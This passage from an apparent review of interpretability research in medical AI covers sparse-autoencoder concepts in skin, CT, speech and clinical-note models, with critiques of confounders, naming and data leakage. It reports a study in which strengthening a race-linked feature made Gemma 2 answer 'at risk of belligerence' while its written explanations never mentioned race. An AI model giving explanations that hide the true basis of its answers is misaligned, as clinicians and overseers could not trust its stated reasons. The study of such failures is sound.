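where *t* is the vector of the description, *v* is the vector of its own image, the sum runs over all images in the batch, and τ is a constant. A description scores well if it fits its own image much better than the others, so "skin lesion" scores badly in a set of skin lesions. Training makes the first model more likely to write high-scoring descriptions. The score rewards anything distinctive, whether or not it is medical, which makes it well suited to finding stickers.

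Xiang and colleagues trained the model on photographs of plants and animals and then applied it unchanged to 29,967 ISIC images. Its concepts included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although it had been given no information about the patches. They used these concepts to flag and remove 6,463 training images. Of the flagged images, 95.5% contained a patch, and the filter caught 83.4% of all images with patches.

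To measure the benefit, they inserted a patch into photographs of cancers that the classifier had recognised. With the patch, the classifier misclassified 74.9% of these cancers as benign before the training data were filtered and 59.9% afterwards. It is still unsafe, since a patch makes it miss three in five of the cancers it would otherwise have found. One likely reason is that the filter left roughly 1,200 images with patches in the training data.

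The patches were already a well-known flaw of this archive. Xiang and colleagues also chose which concepts to filter on using labels that showed which images came from the source with the patches. An unknown bias would have no such labels, so somebody would have to read through the concepts and become suspicious. That is plausible for an orange marker, which people can recognise without being dermatologists, but a subtler cue, such as the lighting of one clinic, would be easier to overlook. Ten volunteers and a language model judged the general quality of the concepts by comparing descriptions of 39 images of plants, animals, galaxies and blood cells.

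### Searching for new signs of disease

*Glyph* reports the most ambitious search so far. Holland and colleagues used 20,391 abdominal CT scans of 14,652 patients at Stanford's main hospital, together with the radiology reports and up to a year of earlier laboratory results. They used a separate foundation model to embed each kind of data and a separate sparse autoencoder to divide each embedding into features, which gave 4,285 features in total.

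The team next tested every feature against 141 diagnoses that patients first received one to four years after the scan. For each diagnosis, they excluded patients who already had it. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression of the diagnosis on *c*, the feature's activity in standard deviations, so an odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of the later diagnosis double with each standard deviation increase in activity.

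The 4,285 features and 141 diagnoses form 604,185 pairs, about 30,000 of which would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The team therefore lowered the threshold to 8.28 × 10⁻⁸ by dividing 0.05 by the number of pairs. It also required an odds ratio above 1. These criteria left 4,463 associations involving 397 features, which *Glyph* calls the high-risk concepts.

| Source of the features | Features | Associations | Share of tested pairs |
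|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 3,315 | 858 | 0.18% |
| CT images | 343 | 2,251 | 4.65% |
| Laboratory values | 627 | 1,354 | 1.53% |

The images supplied 8% of the features but half of the associations. This may be because the image features are broader, so each one covers more patients and is easier to link to an outcome. The team found that the text embeddings gave finer-grained concepts, which fits this explanation.

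Many of the associations are familiar. A report concept for a scarred liver with swollen veins predicted liver cancer, with an odds ratio of 2.45 at the discovery site and between 1.64 and 2.55 in the other three groups of patients. A laboratory concept for high blood urea predicted later stages of kidney disease, dialysis and kidney transplants. The kidney concepts from radiology reports did much worse, which makes sense because a failing kidney can look fairly normal on a scan.

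The team tested replication by applying the frozen autoencoders to patients whose data had not been used in the search. Of the 4,463 associations, 69.3% reappeared in 3,667 other patients from the same hospital and 74.3% in 17,224 patients at a community hospital. The rate was probably higher at the community hospital because it had more patients. At the Mayo Clinic, in another state, fewer than a third of the scans came with laboratory results, so the team tested only the image and report associations. Of those, 54.7% reappeared.

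Associations with concepts from radiology reports were the least likely to reappear at Mayo. "Metastatic disease" had 32 associations, of which 26 reappeared at the community hospital and none at Mayo. *Glyph* attributes this to differences in how the hospitals code diagnoses. Differences in how radiologists write could also contribute, since the autoencoder reconstructed the embeddings of Mayo's reports less accurately.

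The p-values in all of these tests are somewhat too small because the analysis treats each scan as independent, even though some patients had several. The replication rates matter more than any single p-value.

### Allowing for other illnesses

A concept can predict a disease without causing it if both have the same cause. For example, cirrhosis often causes ascites, which is fluid in the abdomen, and can also lead to liver cancer. Ascites therefore predicts liver cancer even if the fluid does not cause it.

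The team adjusted each association for age, sex, body mass index, smoking, alcohol and race, and for up to ten other concepts with strong links to the same diagnosis. The method, double machine learning, has three steps:

1. Predict the diagnosis from the concept and the confounders together. Use those predictions to estimate a baseline *r*, the confounders' contribution to the log odds of the diagnosis.
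2. Predict the activity of the concept, *T*, from the same confounders. The difference between the actual and the predicted activity is *T̃*. For a patient with cirrhosis, *T̃* is the amount of ascites beyond what her cirrhosis would lead one to expect.
3. Find the value of θ that satisfies Σ (*Y* − σ(θ*T* + *r*)) *T̃* = 0, where *Y* is 1 for patients with the diagnosis and 0 for the others.

At the solution, the unexpected part of the concept's activity is no longer related to the prediction errors, and *e*^θ is the adjusted odds ratio. Decision trees make the predictions in the first two steps, so the confounders can interact and have nonlinear effects.

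Only 1,198 associations (26.8%) survived at the discovery site. The losses were very uneven:

| Concept | Source | Associations | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained pattern around the liver (I87) | CT | 96 | 52 |
| Low blood cell counts | Laboratory | 89 | 45 |
| Signs of blocked bile flow | Laboratory | 87 | 49 |
| High blood urea | Laboratory | 76 | 28 |
| Ascites | CT | 68 | 14 |
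| Enlarged spleen | CT | 48 | 30 |
| Calcified heart arteries or valves | Reports | 38 | 6 |

These results are broadly what a doctor would expect. Ascites is a sign of many serious illnesses, and most of its associations disappeared once the analysis accounted for those illnesses. High blood urea kept most of its associations with kidney disease and lost many of the others.

The adjustment leaves out some of the most important confounders. To avoid adjusting a concept for a near copy of itself or for its own consequences, the researchers excluded any other concept whose correlation with it was 0.35 or more. Liver disease enlarges the spleen, but the automatic analysis excluded it because its correlation with the spleen concept was 0.46. An enlarged spleen then appeared to predict liver cancer independently in all four groups of patients. The association weakened when the researchers added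 cirrhosis and other liver findings by hand. *Glyph* acknowledges that the results are sensitive to the threshold and don't establish causes.

The team also tested whether the concepts improve predictions based on what doctors already measure. A language-model agent screened 342,647 papers and reconstructed 411 published risk markers for 21 diagnoses. Adding ten concepts per diagnosis to these markers raised the average AUC in the held-out patients from 0.749 to 0.774. For sepsis it rose from 0.673 to 0.706, and for dementia it didn't improve. The gain is modest, but the comparison is demanding because the published markers include established clinical scores.

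### How the 397 concepts got their names

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the concepts, including the image concepts, without seeing any images. For each concept, it read the radiology reports or laboratory results for 20 scans in which the concept was highly active and 20 in which it had little or no activity. It then used the name to sort 40 new cases, presented in random order, into active and inactive. Half of them were active. A name passed if the model sorted at least 75% of the cases correctly.

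The pass rate was 88.6% for report concepts and 52.5% for image concepts. A judge who guessed would almost never reach 75%, but a judge using an imprecise concept name could. This is because the inactive cases were random patients, and the researchers told the judge to divide the cases into two groups "rather than finding perfect matches". They suggest comparisons with clinically similar patients as future work.

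*Glyph* also states that radiology reports did not consistently document nearly half of the high-risk image concepts, apparently referring to the 47.5% that failed the naming test. These concepts may have failed because radiologists leave the findings out of their reports, which would be an important discovery. They may also have failed because they mixed several unrelated findings, or because the language model missed what the reports had in common. *Glyph* notes that some concepts seemed to need a combination of findings to describe them.

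Radiologists took part only after automatic naming had failed. This happened with I76, an image concept that predicted pneumonia and sepsis. When radiologists looked at scans that activated it, they saw severely swollen loops of bowel filled with fluid. A blocked bowel can let bacteria escape, so the link with infection is plausible. This is the study's best evidence that an image concept can be real but missing from the reports. A stricter test would have mixed in scans with mildly swollen bowels and asked the radiologists which scans activated I76.

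### Why replication doesn't confirm a name

The regression uses only a concept's activity *c*, not its name, so relabelling the ascites concept "gallstones" would leave every odds ratio and replication rate unchanged. The other hospitals also used the same frozen autoencoder, so a feature with the wrong name would have the wrong name there too. For example, if a feature called "calcified aorta" actually responded to wasted muscle, its association with heart attacks would still replicate, because frail patients have more heart attacks everywhere.

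Concept I87 had more associations than any other concept, and 95%, 97% and 76% of them reappeared in the three held-out groups, but nobody knows what it represents. The team covered small cubes of 15 scans and measured how the concept's activity changed, which traced it to the liver, the spleen, the duodenum and the veins between them. It was most strongly correlated with earlier removal of the gallbladder, but adjusting for that surgery did not explain the risk. The researchers suggest that the image model may have learned a sign of disease that medicine has not yet described. The concept could also be a mixture of known signs. The map of the region isn't enough to tell, because it doesn't show whether the concept responds to the width of a vein, the texture of the liver or the traces of surgery.

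An unnamed marker can be worth studying, but a doctor reading a model's explanation needs accurate names. An illustration in *Glyph* explains why a 61-year-old man has a 74.9% predicted risk of chronic kidney disease. It lists "elevated hemoglobin" among the factors that raise his risk and "anemia", which means too little haemoglobin, among his active concepts. Both could be true at different times, because the laboratory data cover a year. Otherwise, at least one name is wrong, and his doctor would have to check the blood results to find out which.

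## Concepts found in speech

Speech-language pathologists, who assess and treat speech and voice disorders, already rate recordings by ear on standard scales. Researchers can use these ratings to check whether a concept is named correctly. But a recording also contains traces of the room, the microphone and the speaker's identity, and a model can use any of them to predict a diagnosis.

### From voice to embedding

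Ng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development*, explain where the audible signs come from. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate, and the voice is clearest when they move symmetrically and close fully. If one fold is paralysed, the voice becomes breathy. The tongue, lips and jaw then shape the sound, so weak or badly timed movements make articulation imprecise. Depression can make speech sparse and monotone. According to *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (2025), models that detect cognitive decline consistently rely on pause patterns and speech rate.

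GRBAS and CAPE-V, two common scales for rating voices, both cover overall severity, roughness, breathiness and strain. GRBAS adds asthenia (a weak voice), and CAPE-V adds pitch and loudness. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Dys-XAI* that such ratings take time and vary between clinicians.

A speech model usually starts from 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. HuBERT, which learned from unlabelled speech by filling in hidden stretches, turns these measurements into one embedding for about every 20 milliseconds, or about 1,500 for half a minute. Whisper, which was trained to transcribe speech, works similarly. A pooling step then combines the embeddings into one for the whole recording, for example by taking a weighted average.

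In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of both models and found features for laughter, whispering and environmental noise. The embeddings therefore contain information about the surroundings as well as the voice.

### Searching a Parkinson's detector for concepts

In *From Black Box to Biomarker*, Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech. They used recordings of 208 patients and 52 people without the disease from the Quebec Parkinson Network. Everyone wore a headset microphone in a quiet room and described the same picture in French, English or both. The researchers set aside 32 people for testing, half of them patients, with equal numbers of men and women and of native French and English speakers. Most of the patients in this group had mild symptoms.

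The detector used Whisper Small without changing its parameters. It learned only how much weight to give each moment of a recording and how to classify the result. Its F1 score was 81.1%, compared with 65.9% for a classifier that used standard acoustic measures. The detector's score was higher in French (87.5%) than in English (75.0%).

With so few speakers, Plantinga and colleagues could not train a dictionary of thousands of features, so they used 64. They also placed the autoencoder after the pooling step, where each clip of up to 30 seconds has only one embedding. Instead of TopK they used a mask, in which one set of weights determines how far a feature is switched on and another determines its strength, which can be negative. The sparsity penalty applies to the mask, so it doesn't shrink the strengths. Replacing the embeddings with their reconstructions lowered the F1 score by less than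 two points, so the dictionary kept most of the information the detector used. However, each feature applies to a whole clip, so it can't show when something happened in it.

Audio features are hard to name from examples, because two clips can resemble each other in many ways. Plantinga and colleagues instead correlated each feature with 33 known measures, including acoustic properties, pauses, word counts, age, sex and language. Four features stood out:

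| Feature | Closest measure | Correlation with that measure | Correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Spectral flux | 0.851 | −0.943 |
| 26 | Spectral flatness | 0.816 | 0.975 |
| 13 | French or English | 0.738 | −0.239 |
| 6 | Harmonic-to-noise ratio | −0.682 | 0.794 |

Spectral flux measures how much the sound changes from one moment to the next:

flux = average over *t* of *A*(*t*) × average over *f* of [*S*(*t*+1,*f*) − *S*(*t*,*f*)]²,

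where *S*(*t*,*f*) is the strength of frequency *f* at moment *t*, and *A*(*t*) is the weight the detector gives that moment. Lively articulation produces high flux. Spectral flatness is high for a hiss and low for a clear tone, while the harmonic-to-noise ratio is low in a breathy or rough voice. The detector thus tended to predict Parkinson's when the sound changed little and contained more noise. Both fit the flatter articulation and breathy or raspy voice that doctors know from the disease.

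Features 61 and 26 may both be versions of the detector's overall score, although their names describe separate cues for articulation and voice quality. Given their correlations with the same prediction, they must correlate with each other at about −0.85 or more strongly.

Plantinga and colleagues report that the link between feature 61 and flux remained significant (*p* < 10⁻²⁰) when they used one clip per test speaker and corrected for 2,112 comparisons. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.851 in 32 people would give a corrected *p*-value of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The reported figure therefore looks too small, but the link is still unlikely to be due to chance.

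One feature corresponded to language, but it correlated only weakly with the prediction. Plantinga and colleagues conclude that the model represents language but doesn't base its score on it. They found no feature that correlated strongly with age, sex or pauses, although one had a correlation of 0.41 with the ratio of speech to silence. They acknowledge that a confounder could still be spread over several features.

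They also compared the speech results with MRI scans. Both flux and the activity of feature 61 correlated with the volume of the putamen, a brain region involved in motor control that can shrink early in Parkinson's, but not with the volumes of three neighbouring regions. This makes a biological explanation more plausible. However, they don't report adjusting for age or head size, and if the analysis pooled patients and controls, any measure that differs between the groups could correlate with putamen volume.

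Plantinga and colleagues also did not remove feature 61 to see whether the predictions changed, or report whether the feature returned after retraining. Aparin and colleagues found that more than half of their features recurred across random starts. However, their autoencoders worked on the encoder layers of Whisper and HuBERT, not on a detector's pooled embedding, so their result doesn't show whether these 64 features would recur.

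### Two studies with concepts named in advance

Only the Parkinson's study discovers concepts. The other two give the model a list of names and train it to score them.

*A Concept-based approach to Voice Disorder Detection* (Ghia, Ciravegna et al., 2025) used recordings from clinics and hospitals in Italy. Of 513 patients, 385 had a written report from the doctor who examined them. The language model Gemini extracted concepts from these reports, making 20 errors in 69 reports that the researchers had labelled by hand. Each report had 14 concepts, so the error rate was about 2%.

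The researchers then trained a concept bottleneck model, with HuBERT as its first stage, to predict nine concepts from the recordings: roughness, breathiness, strain, weakness, diplophonia (two pitches at once) and four grades of dysphonia (a disordered voice). Five more concepts, such as smoking and sex, came from the patient. The model rounded the predicted concepts to yes or no, which limits concept leakage.

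| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HuBERT without concepts | 0.913 |
| Correct concept values given to the classifier | 0.905 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.878 |

Using concepts lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Most of the drop came from errors in predicting the concepts, not from the choice of concepts. The concept predictions were right 84% of the time. The accuracies varied by 2 to 4 points between the ten test folds, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

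The concept list has an unfair advantage because "dysphonia absent" nearly restates the outcome, which is whether the voice is healthy or disordered. Oddly, even the correct concept values gave an accuracy of only 0.905. This may be because Gemini was instructed to record "no" for anything a report didn't mention, so a patient with a voice disorder could be recorded as having no dysphonia.

In *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment*, Chen and Hirschberg (2026) scored concepts with Audio Flamingo Next, a language model that accepts sound. They first fine-tuned it on recordings that experienced clinicians had rated on the GRBAS and CAPE-V voice-quality scales. The model then scored each new clip from 1 to 5 on every concept, and a separate classifier predicted a diagnosis from the average and variation of each speaker's scores.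 The language model did not train on the diagnoses, which reduces the risk of concept leakage.

For depression, Chen and Hirschberg tested 116 speakers, 64 of them depressed. The clinical voice concepts gave an accuracy of 0.758. A second list, about speaking behaviour, gave 0.862, and its most influential concepts were reduced pitch variability and slow tempo. An earlier neural network without a concept bottleneck had reached 0.839. This suggests that a model can use concepts without losing accuracy, but they did not test the same audio model without the bottleneck, so the bottleneck's effect on accuracy remains unknown.

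Dysarthria is speech that is hard to understand because the nervous system controls the muscles poorly. The test for it used only 15 speakers, from a dataset called TORGO. The new model classified 12 of them correctly, an accuracy of 0.800, and so did Vox-Profile, an existing model that scores voice qualities. In grading severity among the eight patients, the new model got six right and the best version of Vox-Profile got five, a difference too small to show which is better.

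### Microphones and silence

Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases to validate automatic dysarthric speech*, tested whether classifiers need speech to detect dysarthria. They trained some on speech alone and others on the gaps between words. On the TORGO database, one method classified every speaker correctly from the gaps but only 71.1% from speech. Recordings of patients were noisier than those of controls, so the classifier could tell the two groups apart by the noise.

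Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, repeated the test on five datasets. These are their F1 scores with embeddings from wav2vec 2.0, another speech model:

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Non-speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's | 0.74 | 0.46 |
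| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 |

On TORGO, the most important acoustic measures concerned loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and settings as well as on the voice. Equalising the volume did not solve the problem, since non-speech alone still gave 0.92. In another sign of the problem, Wu and colleagues found that several of the TORGO recordings that most influenced their model's "severe" ratings were silent, even though the team had already removed silence from the data.

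This matters for the Parkinson's detector because it gives most weight to the quiet parts of a recording. Plantinga and colleagues interpret these as breaths and weak or breathy speech, and cite evidence that breathing pauses can reveal the disease. But background noise is also most audible there. They add noise to the training recordings, which helps, as does using the same equipment for everyone, but that may not be enough. According to its protocol, NeuroVoz recorded everyone with the same equipment in the same environment, yet in one test Jouaiti and Ma got a score of 0.71 using only the non-speech parts and 0.72 using full recordings. The non-speech score fell to 0.54 after they filtered out noise. The filter may have removed breathing as well as room noise, so the test doesn't show which the classifier used.

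A direct test would swap the background noise between patients' and controls' recordings while keeping the breaths and speech. If the predictions changed with the background, "flatter articulation" would be the wrong name for feature 61. Volume needs a separate check because none of the 33 measures is loudness, and flux, as defined above, rises when the same speech is louder.

The same concern applies to Chen and Hirschberg's dysarthria result. Their audio model might give a noisy TORGO recording a higher score for roughness or breathiness. A bottleneck doesn't prevent this, since the noise would affect the prediction through the concept scores.

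### Who is speaking, and what they are asked to say

If the same person appears in the training and test data, a model can recognise the voice and repeat the diagnosis. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed*, measured how much this raises accuracy, using interviews with 189 people. They kept the test clips and the amount of training data the same and changed only whether the training data included other clips from the test speakers. Accuracy in detecting depression was 97.65% with this overlap and 58.74% without it. About 70% of the participants were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" might have been more accurate than the model without the overlap. For dysarthria, *Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-Speaker Dysarthria Detection During Awake Craniotomy* (2026) cites a similar fall, from 97.4% to 53.9%.

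Age and sex also change the voice, and *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) warns that a classifier may partly learn these instead of the disease. In the Quebec data, 64% of patients but 31% of controls were men, and 73% of patients but 44% of controls spoke French as their first language. Plantinga and colleagues corrected for sex during training but relied on the balanced test set and the feature correlations to detect any effect of language.

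Sustaining a vowel, reading a sentence aloud and describing something in one's own words require different skills and produce different sounds. *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (2026) therefore evaluates vowels, rapid syllables and read sentences separately.

| Possible confounder | Plantinga and colleagues | Ghia and colleagues | Chen and Hirschberg |
|---|---|---|---|
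| Microphone and room | Same set-up for all, noise added in training, no test on silence | Several clinics, no check reported | Only head-mounted microphones for TORGO, no test on silence |
| Language and accent | Balanced test set, correlation with features | Italian sentences only, no accent check | No check reported |
| Age and sex | Sex balanced in the test set, both correlated with features | Sex included as a concept, no age check | No check reported |
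| Task | Same picture for all | Same five sentences for all | Same questions for depression, mixed words and sentences for dysarthria |
| Same speaker in training and test | Separate test speakers | Ten-fold cross-validation over the patients' recordings | Each speaker counted once, TORGO speakers held out one at a time |

These precautions matter even more with small datasets. Ng and colleagues examined 59 speech classifiers for Alzheimer's disease and found that reported accuracy tended to be lower for those tested on more data, although more training data should raise accuracy. They blame leakage between training and test data and a tendency to publish only the best results.

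### What clinicians have judged

Clinicians supplied the ratings that Chen and Hirschberg used for fine-tuning, and medical experts helped Ghia and colleagues choose their concepts. The Parkinson's study used no perceptual ratings. None of the three studies reports asking speech-language pathologists to judge the finished explanations, or to listen to clips with high and low activity of a feature and describe the difference.

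Chen and Hirschberg compared their model's scores with clinicians' ratings of other speakers. The average correlation rose from 0.13 before fine-tuning to 0.52 afterwards, which leaves almost three quarters of the variation in the ratings unexplained. How good that is depends on how well clinicians agree with one another, which they don't report. The model would be close to human performance if two clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.6, but far behind if they correlated at 0.9. Clinicians also rated only the clinical voice concepts, not the speaking-behaviour concepts that gave the best results for depression, so nobody has checked whether a high score for "slow tempo" corresponds to speech that a clinician would call slow.

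The Italian reports have a different weakness as a reference. The doctor who noted a breathy voice had also examined the patient and may already have known the diagnosis. A fairer reference would come from several clinicians who hear only the recording and rate it independently.

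## Concepts found in clinical language models

A language model processes a note as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a sparse autoencoder shows which features are active on each token. Researchers can therefore highlight the words that activate a feature. But a feature that is active on "sepsis" could represent the illness, the spelling of the word, or the template line where the word usually appears.

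### One word, several meanings

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied a public dictionary of features for Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google, to hospital discharge summaries. One feature, named "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", was active on replacements of heart valves and tubes. Another, supposedly about highways, was active on "bypass". The names were based on general text, so they had a second language model rename the features using clinical text. Even a better name doesn't show whether a feature responds to the meaning of "bypass" or only to the word.

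*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trains the autoencoder only on medical text and reports features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis rather than for frequent, uninformative tokens.

How strongly a feature activates may also affect what it represents. Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) trained autoencoders on a billion tokens from 50,000 MIMIC-IV notes. In MedGemma, Google's medical model, strongly active features encoded which word was present, and weakly active ones encoded its meaning in context. Naming MedGemma's features from their strongest examples would therefore tend to describe words rather than their meaning in context. OpenBioLLM, a second medical model, spread both kinds of information evenly across strong and weak activations.

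Modi and colleagues also tested both models and GPT-5 on 355 altered versions of cancer cases that physicians had validated. Changing only the format of the prompt shifted accuracy in cancer staging by more than 50%, and the models sometimes gave a definite stage when the case didn't contain enough information to determine it. Retrieval, which supplies a model with extra reference text, affected the two medical models differently. Modi and colleagues link this to how each model encodes information, but the two models also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

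### A feature for race

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether Gemma 2 associates race with stigmatising ideas. They took discharge summaries from MIMIC-III patients recorded as Black or white and noted each feature's highest activation in each summary. They then used a logistic regression with a sparsity penalty to predict race from these values. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the regression could not rely on explicit mentions alone. The most predictive feature alone had an AUC of 0.63 in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 0.72 in the 9-billion-parameter version.

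As expected, this feature was active on "Black" and "African-American". It was also active on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. Other text that activated it concerned cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

To test whether the feature affects outputs, they strengthened it while each model processed summaries of 500 hospital stays. The model had to output the patient's race and a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the written explanations mentioned race as a reason.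 In one example, the answer changed from "no" to "yes" and the explanation cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

The same feature is also active on arrests and violence, so strengthening it may have directly made the patient seem violent, as well as making the patient seem Black. Ahsan and Wallace therefore go too far in describing this as changing only the patient's race. The result still shows that the feature can change an answer for reasons the written explanation leaves out.

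Suppressing the feature worked well in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero lowered it to 46%. Results for gestational hypertension and uterine fibroids followed the same pattern.

The more realistic tasks used notes and case descriptions that were identical except for the patient's stated race and, in the pain cases, name. The models had to judge whether a patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. The third column below shows the difference in the log odds of "yes" between the Black and white versions. The last column shows how much the yes-or-no score changed when Ahsan and Wallace removed all the race features they had found, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

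| Task | Model | Difference by race | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

A difference of 0.51 means the odds of "yes" were about 1.7 times as high for the Black version. Removing the features reduced this difference by only 0.05 and the one for gestational hypertension by 0.03, and had no effect on the other three. Removing the features in five layers at once was no better. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tasks, although it overcorrected in the cocaine task.

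Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in longer notes, information about race is spread over many features and mixed with clinical concepts. Removing enough of these features to eliminate the bias might also remove information about pregnancy or drug use that the model needs.

### Suppressing formatting during training

Suppression may work better if the model learns its task without the unwanted features. Mu and Chen (2026) tried this with a method called CAST in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*. Their models use a discharge note to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Such a model can learn to use separators, headings or standard phrases that happen to be associated with death in one hospital's records.

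CAST has five steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on one layer of an existing clinical language model. The main version has 8,192 features, with 64 active on each token.
2. Have Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the ten passages that activate each feature most. It names the feature, assigns it to a category and decides whether it is related to death within 30 days.
3. Repeat step 2 twice. A feature goes on the suppression list only if all three runs call it a formatting or de-identification artefact and unrelated to death.
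4. Subtract the listed features from the embedding of every token and leave the rest of it unchanged, as Sainsbury and colleagues did with FlatASCEND.
5. Train the layers above on the altered embeddings while the layers below stay fixed.

The list included features for line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace names in MIMIC. Gemini alone decided which features were spurious, and Mu and Chen say that annotation by clinicians would be a stronger check. Three runs of the same language model can all make the same mistake. Gemini also applied a loose standard of relevance, classifying between 71% and 80% of the features as related to death, so CAST is unlikely to have removed much clinical information but may have left many artefacts in place.

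Mu and Chen trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on both MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-III. These are the AUCs with a TopK autoencoder:

| Language model and layer | MIMIC-IV, ordinary training | MIMIC-IV, CAST | MIMIC-III, ordinary training | MIMIC-III, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.843 | 0.803 | 0.828 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.843 |
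| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.853 |

On both datasets, CAST helped in three of the four settings and did slightly worse in the fourth. All the results come from a single random start and from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, which is the source of both databases. The paper's phrase "out-of-hospital mortality" refers to where patients died, not to a test at another hospital. The autoencoders had also trained on 120,000 MIMIC-III notes. There is therefore no accuracy figure for an outside hospital, where the templates would differ and CAST should be most useful.

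The gains depend on which features are blocked. When Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of features, blocking artefacts improved predictions and blocking death-related features made them worse. They also tried deleting visible artefacts from the notes before training. With ClinicalBERT at layer 11, this gave an AUC of 0.855, almost as good as CAST's 0.858. In the other three settings, the AUC was 0.015 to 0.02 lower than CAST's.

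Mu and Chen also report better calibration, meaning that predicted risks come closer to actual death rates. The improvement is real, but calibration was very poor to begin with. The best CAST model on MIMIC-IV had a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome) of 0.051. About 3.6% of the test patients died, so predicting a 3.6% risk for everyone would score about 0.035, which is better. The training procedure gives deaths extra weight, which probably inflates the predicted risks.

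### Directions built from diagnosis codes

Another group started from concepts that experts had already labelled. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used the main diagnosis code of up to 8,617 MIMIC-IV discharge notes to sort them into 17 chapters of the ICD, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. For each chapter *C*, they computed a direction,

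*v*(*C*) = *W*ₔ (average *z* inside *C* − average *z* outside *C*),

where *z* holds the feature strengths for a note and *W*ₔ is the autoencoder's decoder. They call the result a concept centre. The method tests for chosen concepts, as Mincu and colleagues' concept vectors do, and so is not unsupervised discovery.

All 11 open models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested contained such directions. At the best layer, the best single features separated a chapter from the others with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. To check that the features respond to more than disease names, they took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active on other texts. In the Qwen models, a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated two or three of the ten. Full notes from a neighbouring chapter activated fewer than one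 on average, and sentences about sport or food activated almost none.

The neighbouring notes are a good control for templates, because they have the same headings and layout, but not for vocabulary. A circulatory note contains words such as "stent" and "catheterisation" that a respiratory note mostly lacks. The features also separated the chapters almost as well in the earliest layers as in later ones, as one would expect if the separation depended heavily on individual words.

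Next, the researchers asked each model to choose the correct chapter from 17 lettered options and added the correct chapter's direction to the embedding just before the answer. The probability of the correct letter rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models but by only 0.1 to 1.9 points in the Gemma models. In two of the Gemma models, the direction raised it no more than random directions of the same size did. Subtracting the direction lowered the probability of the correct letter. This makes it more plausible that the models normally use this information to answer, though a large enough change away from the correct answer could lower the probability even in a model that doesn't normally use it.

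The most useful result is that being able to read a concept from a layer is a poor guide to whether changing it there will affect the answer. In one Qwen model, changing the direction shifted the probability by 0.283 in the most responsive layers and by 0.022 in others where the chapter was about equally easy to read.

Steering also helped when three models wrote free-text diagnoses, adding 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred cases. But the researchers had to know the correct chapter to choose the direction, and steering toward the wrong chapter made the diagnoses worse. They argue that a hospital often knows which department a patient is in. The hospital could put that information in the prompt instead of steering. In the multiple-choice task, telling a model that it was the appropriate specialist raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points.

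An orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared pairs of answers to questions about muscles and bones. They preferred the answer with stronger activity in the matching direction 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Among the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity, the figure rose to 76%, but it comes from only about 50 judgements by two people who rated the same cases. Since the researchers measured activity while the model was writing, the activity may only show which answer stayed closer to the topic.

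### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model can contain the information it needs and still answer wrongly. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which 144 described a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of the hazards (45%), but a linear classifier trained on its embeddings separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and action.

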